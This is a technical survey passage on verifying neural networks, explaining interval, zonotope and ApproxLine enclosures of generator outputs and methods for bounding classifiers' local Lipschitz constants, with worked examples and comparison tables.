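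Abu Zaid and colleagues then timed proofs of a true property, that the classifier labels every image in a region as 0. Marabou and ERAN, a less exact tool based on zonotopes, both finished within seconds for classifiers of up to 15 layers, though Marabou was up to 70 times slower. When they enlarged the region, Marabou timed out at 200 seconds on a region that ERAN verified within 20 milliseconds. But because an $\ell_1$ ball in 100 dimensions isn't a zonotope, these proofs covered only part of the 1% set, which itself accounts for just one generated image in a hundred.

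A more basic difficulty is that the densest 1% contains some very strange images. In 100 dimensions, the $\ell_1$ norm of a standard Laplacian vector is nearly always close to 100, and its 1st percentile is about 78. The 1% ball therefore includes vectors in which one coordinate is nearly 78 and all others are zero, although the chance that a given coordinate reaches 78 is about $10^{-34}$. Nothing like this occurred in the flow's training. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that such vectors often produce images unlike the data and that solvers' counterexamples tend to come from these extremes.

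They partly address this with a prior whose samples have a norm that does not grow with the dimension. They draw the $\ell_1$ norm from a log-normal distribution with a median of about 2.7, which reduces the 1% radius to about 0.85. This prior also fitted full-size digits better than the Laplacian or the Gaussian. They describe calibrating such density sets as an open problem that deserves more attention.

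### Interval arithmetic

Once the region is fixed, the simplest way to enclose its images is to push a box through the generator one layer at a time. Jordan and Dimakis state that if a box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the tightest box around its image under a linear layer $x\mapsto Ax+b$ has centre $Ac+b$ and half-widths $|A|r$, where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. A ReLU turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. The last layer gives an image box. The procedure takes about as much computation as running the generator twice.

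Each step gives the tightest possible box, but the final box can still be very loose because a box doesn't record how its coordinates depend on each other. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example. One unit holds $x$, another holds $-x$, and a third adds them. The sum is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0,1]$ interval arithmetic adds $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$ and gets $[-1,1]$.

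The same thing happens to the V-shaped generator $g(z)=(z,|z|)$ from the previous section. A ReLU network can compute the second pixel as

$$|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

For $z$ in $[-1,1]$ each term lies in $[0,1]$, so interval arithmetic returns $[0,2]$ for the sum and $[-1,1]\times[0,2]$ for the image box. The tight box is $[-1,1]\times[0,1]$, since at most one of the two terms can be positive at a time. The interval bound is looser because it treats the two terms as independent.

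With only one hidden layer, the box is already twice as tall as necessary, and each layer of a deep generator inflates it further. Giacomarra and colleagues found the bounds from interval arithmetic too conservative to use on their path generators, so they switched to CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear unit between two linear functions of its input.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of some of these dependencies. It is the set

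$$\{\,c+G\varepsilon \;:\; \varepsilon\in[-1,1]^m\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and each column of the matrix $G$ is a direction in which one may move away from the centre. In two dimensions, two directions give a parallelogram and three can give a hexagon. A latent box is a zonotope with one direction per coordinate. To find the range of any coordinate, one takes its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of $G$.

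Zonotopes add error only at nonlinear layers, whereas intervals also add it at linear ones. A linear layer $x\mapsto Ax+b$ maps the zonotope $(c,G)$ exactly to the zonotope $(Ac+b,\,AG)$. In the textbook example, the two units hold $0.5+0.5\varepsilon_1$ and $-0.5-0.5\varepsilon_1$. Both contain the same $\varepsilon_1$, so their sum is exactly 0.

At a ReLU whose input ranges over $[l,u]$, there are three cases. If $l\ge0$, the unit is always on and the zonotope passes through unchanged. If $u\le0$, the output is 0. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU's graph has a corner inside it, and we need a shape that covers the corner. The usual choice is a parallelogram whose lower and upper faces have slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$:

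$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\in\;\lambda x+\eta+\eta\,[-1,1],\qquad \eta=\frac{u(1-\lambda)}{2}.$$

The computer multiplies the unit's row by $\lambda$, adds $\eta$ to the centre, and adds a new direction of size $\eta$ with its own $\varepsilon$. For $l=-1$ and $u=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=0.25$. The output then ranges over $[-0.5,1]$, which is wider than the interval bound of $[0,1]$ and includes negative values that a ReLU cannot produce. But the output still depends on the input through the term $\lambda x$, which usually gives tighter bounds in later layers.

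Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through a small network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. The true output range is $[0,2]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[0,3]$, since the two terms lie in $[0,2]$ and $[0,1]$. For the zonotope, write $x_1=0.5+0.5\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2=0.5+0.5\varepsilon_2$. The first ReLU is always on and holds $1+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.5\varepsilon_2$. The second has an input between $-1$ and $1$, so it becomes $0.25+0.25\varepsilon_1-0.25\varepsilon_2+0.25\varepsilon_3$. The sum is

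$$1.25+0.75\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2+0.25\varepsilon_3,$$

which ranges over $[0,2.5]$. (Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 where the formula gives $\eta=0.25$. Their enclosure is still sound, but its range is $[0,3]$, no better than intervals.)

Many generators end in a tanh or sigmoid layer to keep pixel values in range, and the same approach handles these layers with a different parallelogram. For tanh on a positive interval, Jordan and Dimakis use the chord between the endpoints as the lower face and the parallel tangent as the upper face. They prove that no enclosing parallelogram with vertical sides has a smaller area. Their parallelogram for tanh is tighter than the one in earlier zonotope software.

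A zonotope gains one direction for every ReLU that might be either on or off, so a generator with tens of thousands of units can add tens of thousands of directions. Albarghouthi mentions that practical tools remove some of them along the way, which makes the enclosure looser.

In the V example, the classifier $f$ has slope 14.9 where $x_1-x_2$ exceeds 0.1 and slope 1 elsewhere. No generated image lies in the steep region, so a good enclosure should exclude that region.

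| Latent box | Interval enclosure | Steepest slope of $f$ there | Zonotope enclosure | Steepest slope of $f$ there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | $[-1,1]\times[0,2]$ | 14.9 | $[-1,1]\times[0,1]$ | 14.9 |
| $[0.5,1]$ | $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$ | 14.9 | segment from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| $[0.5,0.6]$ | $[0.5,0.6]\times[0.5,0.6]$ | 1 | segment from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.6,0.6)$ | 1 |

For $z$ in $[0.5,1]$ both ReLUs have inputs of fixed sign, so the zonotope is exact. Both pixels equal $0.75+0.25\varepsilon_1$, their difference is 0, and the steep region is gone. The interval box contains the point $(1,0.5)$, where $f$ is steep. Cutting the latent box into five pieces of width 0.1 also fixes this, because two pixels in the same interval of width 0.1 cannot differ by more than 0.1. (In floating-point arithmetic, slightly narrower pieces would be safer.)

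For $z$ in $[-1,1]$ the zonotope does worse than one might hope. The second pixel becomes

$$(0.25+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2)+(0.25-0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_3)=0.5+0.25\varepsilon_2+0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

The terms in $\varepsilon_1$ cancel. This gives the correct range of $[0,1]$, but nothing now links the second pixel to the first, so the zonotope is just the tight image box, including the point $(1,0)$. A better zonotope is the diamond with corners $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which contains the whole V, has the same area as the box, and never enters the steep region. The standard ReLU step does not produce it, because it handles each unit separately, without accounting for which directions matter to $f$. Albarghouthi remarks that zonotopes can enclose an activation function in infinitely many ways and that it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

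### ApproxLine: following a segment through the network

The image set of a good generator is usually not convex, so boxes and zonotopes, which are convex, usually can't represent it exactly. If the latent region is a line segment, however, its image can be computed exactly. A piecewise-linear network maps a straight segment to a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever some ReLU switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compute this chain one layer at a time with a method called ExactLine. It finds the points where a ReLU's input crosses zero, cuts the segments there, and applies the layer to the endpoints. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

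In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) found that this growth is tolerable for classifiers but a serious problem for generators, whose outputs bend a lot. Their method, ApproxLine, keeps most of the chain exact and replaces clusters of small neighbouring pieces with boxes. It propagates segments through the network by cutting them, and boxes by interval arithmetic. ApproxLine is equivalent to ExactLine if it never merges pieces, and to plain interval arithmetic if it boxes the initial segment at the start.

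Each piece also has a weight, the probability that a latent vector drawn uniformly from the original segment ends up in that piece. Cutting a segment divides its weight in proportion to length, and merging pieces adds their weights. The method tracks exactly how probability is distributed along a segment, but only the total probability in a box.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs. The decoder has turned the latent segment into a chain through the points

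$$(1,2),\;(-1,3),\;(-1,3.5),\;(1,4.5),\;(3.5,2),$$

and its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

1. The chain passes through a ReLU layer. The first coordinate changes sign along the first and third pieces, so ApproxLine cuts each of them in half. This makes six pieces with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Negative first coordinates become 0.
2. The first five pieces are now short and close together. ApproxLine replaces them with one box whose opposite corners are $(0,2)$ and $(1,4.5)$. The box gets their total weight of 0.6, and the last piece remains a segment with weight 0.4.
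3. The final linear layer maps the box and the segment to scores for two classes.
4. Class 1 wins everywhere in the box. On the segment there is at least one point where it loses, with scores of 2.75 against 3.

The probability of class 1 is therefore at least 0.6. A simple upper bound counts every piece on which class 1 wins anywhere. The segment starts at $(1,4.5)$, a corner of the box, so class 1 wins there and the upper bound is 1. Because the distribution along the segment is uniform, ApproxLine can also cut the segment at the decision boundary and compute exactly what fraction of it class 1 wins. A box cannot be split like this, so if one straddled the boundary, all of its weight would go into the gap between the two bounds. In this example, merging loses no precision and reduces the number of stored points from seven to four.

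ApproxLine's implementation merges segments before each convolutional layer, but only on chains of more than 1,000 points. It goes along the chain, puts short segments into boxes and joins neighbouring boxes into a cluster, which ends when it reaches a long segment or a size limit. If ApproxLine runs out of memory, it starts again with coarser settings.

The main experiments used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes such as "bald" or "young". The decoder had 74,128 units and produced 64 by 64 images from 32 latent coordinates. The attribute detector had 24,676 units. Mirman and colleagues took 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes and asked how often the detector outputs the same attributes along the segment between their encodings. Each method had 60 seconds per problem, and a failure was recorded as the uninformative bound $[0,1]$.

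- ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds.
- The exact method often ran out of the graphics card's 12 GB of memory.
- Random sampling, set to reach the same precision with 99.99% confidence, often ran out of time.
- A hybrid of boxes and zonotopes was the fastest but proved nothing.

More precise zonotopes needed too much memory for these networks, so Mirman and colleagues repeated the comparison on handwritten digits with an adapted architecture. Two kinds of zonotope again failed to prove anything on 100 pairs. The exact method succeeded every time but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

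They then certified changes to faces. For one photograph and its mirror image, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same for every intermediate pose with each of four autoencoders. When they added a moustache by moving along a latent direction, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" did not always stay the same, and they bounded the probability that it did between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

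The last result is very precise, but it concerns a uniform draw from one line through a 32-dimensional space, so it gives no probability for faces drawn from the prior. The later version of the work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renames the verifier GenProve and describes further changes to faces, such as to age and hair colour.

### The average of two faces

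Mirman and colleagues attribute the zonotopes' failure to their convexity. A convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. If one image shows a head turned to the left and the other a head turned to the right, the average looks like a double exposure. At the latent midpoint, the generator instead produces a face looking straight ahead, and it doesn't produce the double exposure anywhere on the segment.

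Any convex enclosure of the two poses must still include the double exposure, and better parallelograms or more directions cannot remove it. If the classifier mislabels that image, no convex method can certify the label for the whole set, even if the classifier labels every real pose correctly.

The experiments fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the zonotopes were also much looser than the smallest convex set, and that looseness alone might have made them fail. Running the classifier on the pixel averages would help separate the two causes. Wherever it classified the averages correctly, something else must have caused the failure.

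ApproxLine avoids the double exposure because a union of segments and small boxes need not be convex. This works for claims about labels, which concern one image at a time, but it does not carry over directly to Lipschitz constants in pixel distance. As the hairpin in the previous section showed, deriving such a constant from slopes requires bounding the slope along the straight line between two images, and here the middle of that line is the double exposure. For Lipschitz constants, the only way to exclude averages that don't resemble faces is to make the region small enough that its images all look alike, since the average of two nearly identical poses is still close to a face.

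### Cutting the region into pieces

In one dimension, using small regions takes little computation. Cutting a latent interval into $n$ equal pieces takes $n$ runs of the enclosure method, and each piece has $1/n$ of the original width. For the V with $z$ in $[0.5,1]$, one interval box has an area of 0.25, while the five boxes of width 0.1 have a total area of 0.05. In this example, the area covered by unwanted images is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

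The placement of the cuts also matters. With a single cut at $z=0$, where the V has its corner, zonotopes enclose both arms exactly. Interval arithmetic needs ten boxes to exclude the steep region for all $z$ in $[-1,1]$. One box covers $z$ from $-1$ to $0.1$, where the first pixel is at most 0.1 and the second is never negative. The other nine cover the rest in steps of 0.1.

Cutting every coordinate of a $d$-dimensional box into $n$ pieces gives $n^d$ boxes. With ten pieces per coordinate and 20 coordinates, that is $10^{20}$ boxes, which would take about three million years at a million boxes per second. VeriFlow's small digit images have 100 latent coordinates, and halving each one gives about $10^{30}$ boxes. Halving only one coordinate gives two boxes, but it shortens the diagonal of a cube by less than 0.4%, so the images in each half are almost as varied as before.

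A few small boxes do not solve the problem, because they contain almost none of the prior's mass. A box of width 0.1 at the origin has a mass of about 0.04 in one dimension, but only $0.04^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$, in 20 dimensions.

Verifiers therefore cut only the boxes that fail, and only along coordinates that seem to affect the bound, instead of using a uniform grid. This is called branch and bound. If only three of 100 coordinates affected the bound, cutting each of the three into ten would produce 1,000 boxes. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) further reduces the number of pieces by using the structure of zonotopes. The input set and the enclosure of the outputs depend on the same $\varepsilon$ weights, so a condition on the outputs translates into a condition on the inputs. The verifier can then discard inputs that cannot lead to an unsafe output. With either method, the number of pieces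 still grows exponentially when many coordinates affect the bound at once.

Giacomarra and colleagues instead search for a latent vector whose path satisfies the safety requirements by a wide margin. They put a box of half-width 0.01 around it and enlarge the box in steps of 0.005 as long as the verifier can prove that every path generated from it is safe. They build at most 20 such boxes for a GAN and five for a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into data over several steps. This avoids the grid, but each enlargement requires another run of the verifier. A run took about two minutes for the GANs and about two hours for the diffusion models, which need as many latent coordinates as outputs. The diffusion model for the three-dimensional drone flights was too large to verify.

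## Bounding the classifier's constant on the enclosed region

Once a convex region encloses the generated images, the generator is no longer needed. The remaining task is to find an upper bound on the slope of the classifier $f$ over that region of pixel space, which is usually a box. If no ReLU switched on or off inside the region, $f$ would be linear there and a single Jacobian would give the exact constant. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs that do switch.

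### Interval bounds on the Jacobian

The basic calculation dates from 2018, when Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published an algorithm called Fast-Lip. The idea takes four steps.

1. Push the region through the classifier, with intervals or zonotopes, to get a range $[l,u]$ for the input of every ReLU.
2. Give a ReLU a slope of 1 if $l>0$ and a slope of 0 if $u<0$. Otherwise the ReLU is unsettled, and its slope may be anything in $[0,1]$.
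3. Multiply the weight matrices and slopes together in interval arithmetic, from the output back to the pixels. This gives an interval for every entry of the Jacobian.
4. Replace each interval with its largest absolute value, and take the norm of the resulting matrix $B$.

The last step is sound because, for any change $v$ to the image and any Jacobian $J$ in the region, the absolute value of each entry of $Jv$ is at most the matching entry of $B|v|$. Here $|v|$ is the vector of absolute values of the entries of $v$, so it has the same norm as $v$. The bound also holds at kinks, since the interval $[0,1]$ includes every slope a ReLU can have at zero.

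Take a network with two pixels and two layers of ReLUs:

$$a_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad a_2=x_1-x_2,$$
$$b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2),\qquad b_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)-3.5,$$
$$f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_2).$$

Let $f$ be the gap between two class scores, so that the certified radius is $f/L$. The gap is 2 at the image $(1,0.5)$, and the nearest image with a gap of zero is $(1,0)$, which is 0.5 away.

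On a box of half-width 0.1 around this image, interval arithmetic gives $a_1$ in $[1.3,1.7]$, $a_2$ in $[0.3,0.7]$, $b_1$ in $[0.6,1.4]$ and $b_2$ in $[-1.9,-1.1]$. None of these intervals contains zero, so the ReLU on $b_2$ is off throughout the box, the other three are on, and $f$ is affine there. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $f$ as $(2,0)$ with respect to $(b_1,b_2)$, $(2,-2)$ with respect to $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(0,4)$ with respect to the pixels, so its Lipschitz constant on the box is exactly 4.

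On a larger box of half-width 0.5, $a_1$ stays positive, in $[0.5,2.5]$, but $a_2$ ranges over $[-0.5,1.5]$, $b_1$ over $[-1,2.5]$ and $b_2$ over $[-3,0.5]$, so three of the four ReLUs can be either active or inactive. The slopes with respect to the $b$'s become $[0,2]$ and $[0,3]$, those with respect to the $a$'s become $[0,5]$ and $[-2,3]$, and those with respect to the pixels become $[-2,8]$ and $[-3,7]$. The largest absolute values for the two pixels are 8 and 7, which give an $\ell_2$ bound of $\sqrt{113}\approx10.6$.

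| Box half-width | Source of the ReLU ranges | Slope in $x_1$ | Slope in $x_2$ | $\ell_2$ bound | $\ell_\infty$ bound | Certified $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | intervals | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | intervals | $-2$ to 8 | $-3$ to 7 | 10.6 | 15 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | zonotope | $-2$ to 2 | 0 to 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | exact values | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| all inputs | exact values | | | 7.2 | 10 | 0.28 |

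The interval bound on the larger box is worse than the global constant, even though the true constant there is still 4. (In this network the product of the layer norms happens to equal the global constant, which is rare.) The bound is loose partly because the interval ranges are too wide. On this box $b_2$ never rises above $-0.5$, so its ReLU is always off, but interval arithmetic fails to show this. A zonotope puts $b_2$ between about $-2.6$ and $-0.25$, which proves that the ReLU is off and lowers the bound to 4.5.

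PROLIP applies an interval calculation of this kind to image boxes, and ZLip, a relative for generators, uses zonotopes instead.

The last step also discards the signs of the slopes, which are useful. On the small box, $f$ rises with $x_2$ and does not depend on $x_1$, so only darkening the second pixel could change the label. Shi and colleagues used signs this way on a network that predicts from census data whether someone has a high income. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the network's confidence in a high income rises with hours worked, but they could prove the same about age for only 40.

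### Exact constants

Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP to find the exact constant with a mixed-integer programming solver. Such a solver maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each unsettled ReLU gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If its input $z$ lies in $[l,u]$, the inequalities $l(1-a)\le z\le ua$ make $a$ agree with the sign of $z$. The Jacobian calculation then has to multiply some quantity $t$, with known range $[L,U]$, by $a$. Multiplication is not linear, but the inequalities

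$$La\le y\le Ua,\qquad t-U(1-a)\le y\le t-L(1-a)$$

force $y=t$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. The whole network and its derivative thus become one list of linear inequalities.

LipMIP handles the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms on any bounded region with flat faces, including boxes and zonotopes. It is mainly useful as a reference for measuring other methods. Jordan and Dimakis ran it on networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, over boxes of half-width 0.1. They also ran it on similar networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, over the whole unit cube.

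| Method | Type of result | Error on digits | Time on digits | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| LipMIP with fractional $a$ allowed | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
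| Largest sampled slope | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |

Fast-Lip did well on the small boxes and badly on the whole cube, as the worked example suggests. LipSDP, explained below, ignores the region and measures distance in $\ell_2$, so it is at a disadvantage when its result is converted to $\ell_\infty$, especially on small boxes.

Exact values also allow fair comparisons between training methods. Jordan and Dimakis found that penalising large weights, a common form of regularisation, increased the true constant in their experiment, while adversarial training was the most effective way they found to reduce it. The errors of the other methods of estimating the constant grew during training, so a bound may rise partly because it is getting looser.

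Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid upper bound, but this bound may be useless. On a three-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues got a bound of 457 after 1,000 seconds, whereas multiplying the layer norms gave 49. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) takes a related approach with quadratic constraints. It computes a lower and an upper bound and states conditions under which they equal the exact constant.

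### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

In the worked example, the zonotope ranges still gave an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 6 when the true constant is 4. The remaining slack arises because interval arithmetic treats the entries of the Jacobian as independent, so terms that should cancel between them do not. Let $t$ be the slope of $f$ in $b_1$, somewhere between 0 and 2, and let $s$ be the slope of the unsettled ReLU on $a_2$. The two entries of the Jacobian are then $t-ts$ and $t+ts$. Neither is negative, so their absolute values sum to $2t$, which is at most 4.

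Shi and colleagues keep track of such relationships. They treat the calculation of the Jacobian as a second network attached to the first, and bound each quantity in it by linear functions of earlier ones. The difficult step is the product of a slope $J$ in $[L,U]$ and an unsettled ReLU's slope in $[0,1]$. If $J$ may have either sign, the product lies between $\min(J,0)$ and $\max(J,0)$, and they enclose these two bent lines between straight ones. For $J$ in $[-1.5,1.5]$ the straight lines are

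$$0.5J-0.75\;\le\;\text{product}\;\le\;0.5J+0.75.$$

The gap between the two straight lines is 1.5, half the gap of 3 that intervals leave. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. They also show that RecurJac, a 2019 improvement on Fast-Lip, is the special case of their method that uses intervals at this step.

If time allows, branch and bound tightens the result further by splitting on ReLUs instead of latent coordinates. It picks a ReLU not yet known to be on or off, bounds the constant separately for each case, and repeats this on whichever case has the largest bound so far. The largest bound among the cases not yet split is valid for the whole region.

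On a network small enough for LipMIP, the exact constant was 12.13, and the linear method gave a bound of 12.28 without branching. The next table shows $\ell_\infty$ results for larger image classifiers, averaged over boxes around 100 test images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
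|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| Digits, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Branching for about a minute cut the first figure from 688 to 397 but barely changed the second. These bounds are much tighter than those from earlier methods, but most are still too large to certify much. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is the margin divided by $2L$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a large margin of 10 with a constant of 397 certifies a change of 0.013 per pixel, about three of the 255 grey steps. With the same margin, a constant of 5,473 certifies less than a quarter of a step, and a constant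 of 1.05 million certifies about a thousandth of a step.

### Semidefinite programs

For the $\ell_2$ norm, the most successful methods descend from LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares two inputs directly instead of bounding the Jacobian at each point. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between a quantity's values at the two inputs. If a ReLU with input $v$ and output $\phi$ has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

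$$(\Delta\phi-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta\phi-\beta\,\Delta v)\le0,$$

because $\Delta\phi$ lies between $\alpha\,\Delta v$ and $\beta\,\Delta v$. The method looks for a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each ReLU and the largest number $F$ such that

$$\|\Delta x\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i(\Delta\phi_i-\alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\Delta\phi_i-\beta_i\Delta v_i)-F\,\|\Delta y\|^2\ge0$$

whatever values the $\Delta\phi_i$ take, where $x$ is the network's input and $y$ its output. For a real pair of inputs no term of the sum is positive, so $F\|\Delta y\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2$, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt F$. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

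For the one-unit network $y=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the left side equals

$$(\Delta x-\Delta\phi)^2+(1-9F)\,\Delta\phi^2.$$

This is never negative if $F\le1/9$, which gives the correct constant of 3. On a region where the ReLU is always off, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0 and the middle term is $\lambda\,\Delta\phi^2$. Raising $\lambda$ then allows $F$ to grow without limit, so the bound falls to zero, which is again correct.

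LipSDP uses the same slope bounds everywhere, so it gives a global constant. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) develops a local version, with extra constraints that describe ReLUs more accurately. It also gives a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. The semidefinite programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara, Dai and colleagues first build a smaller network that has the same outputs near the given image.

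### Local slope bounds, layer by layer

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) use local slope bounds and replace the single large program with a small one for each layer. They prove that the inequality above still gives a valid constant if every neuron has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that narrower slope bounds never make the best attainable bound worse. Given an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ around an image, the algorithm does the following at each layer.

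1. It bounds how fast each neuron's input can change with the image. In the first layer this constant is the length of the neuron's row of weights. Later it is $\sqrt{wM^{-1}w^\top}$, where $w$ is the row of weights and the matrix $M$ summarises the layers so far.
2. It multiplies this constant by $r$, and adds and subtracts the result from the neuron's value at the central image. This gives a range for the neuron's input.
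3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that range.
4. It chooses the weights $\lambda$ for the layer and updates $M$.

In the worked example, $a_2$ is 0.5 at the centre and its row of weights has length $\sqrt2$. Over a ball of radius 0.1, $a_2$ stays within $0.5\pm0.14$, so the ReLU is always on. Over a ball of radius 0.5, the range is $0.5\pm0.71$, so the ReLU may be on or off. The method also works for smooth activations. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which Luo and colleagues note in correcting an earlier figure of 1, and it is much smaller far from zero.

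Of the three variants, "Acc" chooses a separate $\lambda$ for every neuron, "Fast" chooses one per layer, and "CF" replaces the optimisation with a formula. For random networks with 60 neurons per layer, going from 5 to 25 layers raised LipSDP's running time from 4 to 417 seconds and Acc's from 6 to 36 seconds. CF never took more than about 0.3 seconds.

To see how much smaller regions tighten the bounds, Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball around one input of a random five-layer network. No valid bound can be lower than the slope at the centre, which was 0.235. The product of the layer norms was 67.

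| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At a radius of 1/625, Acc and Fast match the slope at the centre to three digits, so they are essentially exact. CF levels off at about 10. Its formula replaces every positive lower slope bound with zero, so it treats a unit that is always on as one that might switch off. This probably explains the difference.

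In deeper networks, the bound tightens abruptly as the radius shrinks. With 30 layers, Acc's bound fell from about 85,000 at radius 1/5 to 0.009 at radius 1/25, probably because settling neurons in early layers narrows the ranges in later ones, which settles more neurons. The bound then rose from 0.0021 at radius 1/125 to 0.0022 at radius 1/625, but 0.0021 is valid for both because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

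Whether a region of a given size benefits is therefore hard to predict. For 60-layer networks and a radius of 1, Acc gave $9\times10^{-8}$ with 120 neurons per layer, when LipSDP gave 360. With 100 neurons per layer it gave 6,496, slightly worse than LipSDP's 5,743. (LipSDP had to split these networks into blocks of ten layers and multiply the results.)

### A standard and a robustly trained network

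Xu and Sivaranjani also compared two handwritten-digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% accuracy. They trained one in the standard way and the other with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian, which should make it more robust. They used Fast to bound each network's Lipschitz constant around the same 20 images, and attacked both networks with projected gradient descent, a standard search for adversarial examples.

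| Radius | Standard: bound | Robust: bound | Standard: attack success | Robust: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 (mean) | 7.4 (mean) | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The robust network had smaller bounds and fewer successful attacks at every radius tested. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two networks. At the smallest radius, the attack rates are close to the networks' ordinary error rates, so they are probably not very informative about robustness.

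At a radius of 1/2, each network's bound was the same for all 20 images to at least six digits. The ranges had become so wide that the slope bounds no longer depended on the image, so the result depended only on the weights. At a radius of 1/256, the standard network's bounds varied from 14.6 to 21.1 across the images.

For the robust network, Xu and Sivaranjani converted the bounds into certified radii and kept the largest radius for each image. The mean was 0.0122, 6.14 times the mean from the product of the layer norms. Most of this gain came from the bound at radius 1/2, which uses no local information but was already 60, compared with 236 for the product, a factor of 3.9. Smaller regions contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6. This agrees with Tsuzuku and colleagues' measurements, which suggested that most of the looseness comes from how one computes the bound.

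The certified radii are also very small. A radius of 0.0122, spread evenly over 784 pixels, is about a ninth of one grey step per pixel, and attacks forty times larger succeeded on only 4% of images. A finer choice of ball radii would help a little, because the ball's radius limited the certified radius for eight of the 20 images.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested this method only on balls. The smallest ball around a 784-pixel image box of half-width 0.01 has a radius of 0.28, and at that radius the digit classifiers' bounds had lost nearly all local information. However, the proof requires only slope bounds that hold throughout the region, so the method could be adapted to a box by computing those bounds directly with intervals or zonotopes.

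### Sampled estimates

In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, the sampling-based estimate CLEVER was 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on the synthetic ones. The low estimate makes the supposed safe radius about 1.6 times too large, and because the error can go either way, no fixed correction makes CLEVER safe. The largest sampled slope can only err on the low side, since it never exceeds the true constant, but it cannot certify a radius either.

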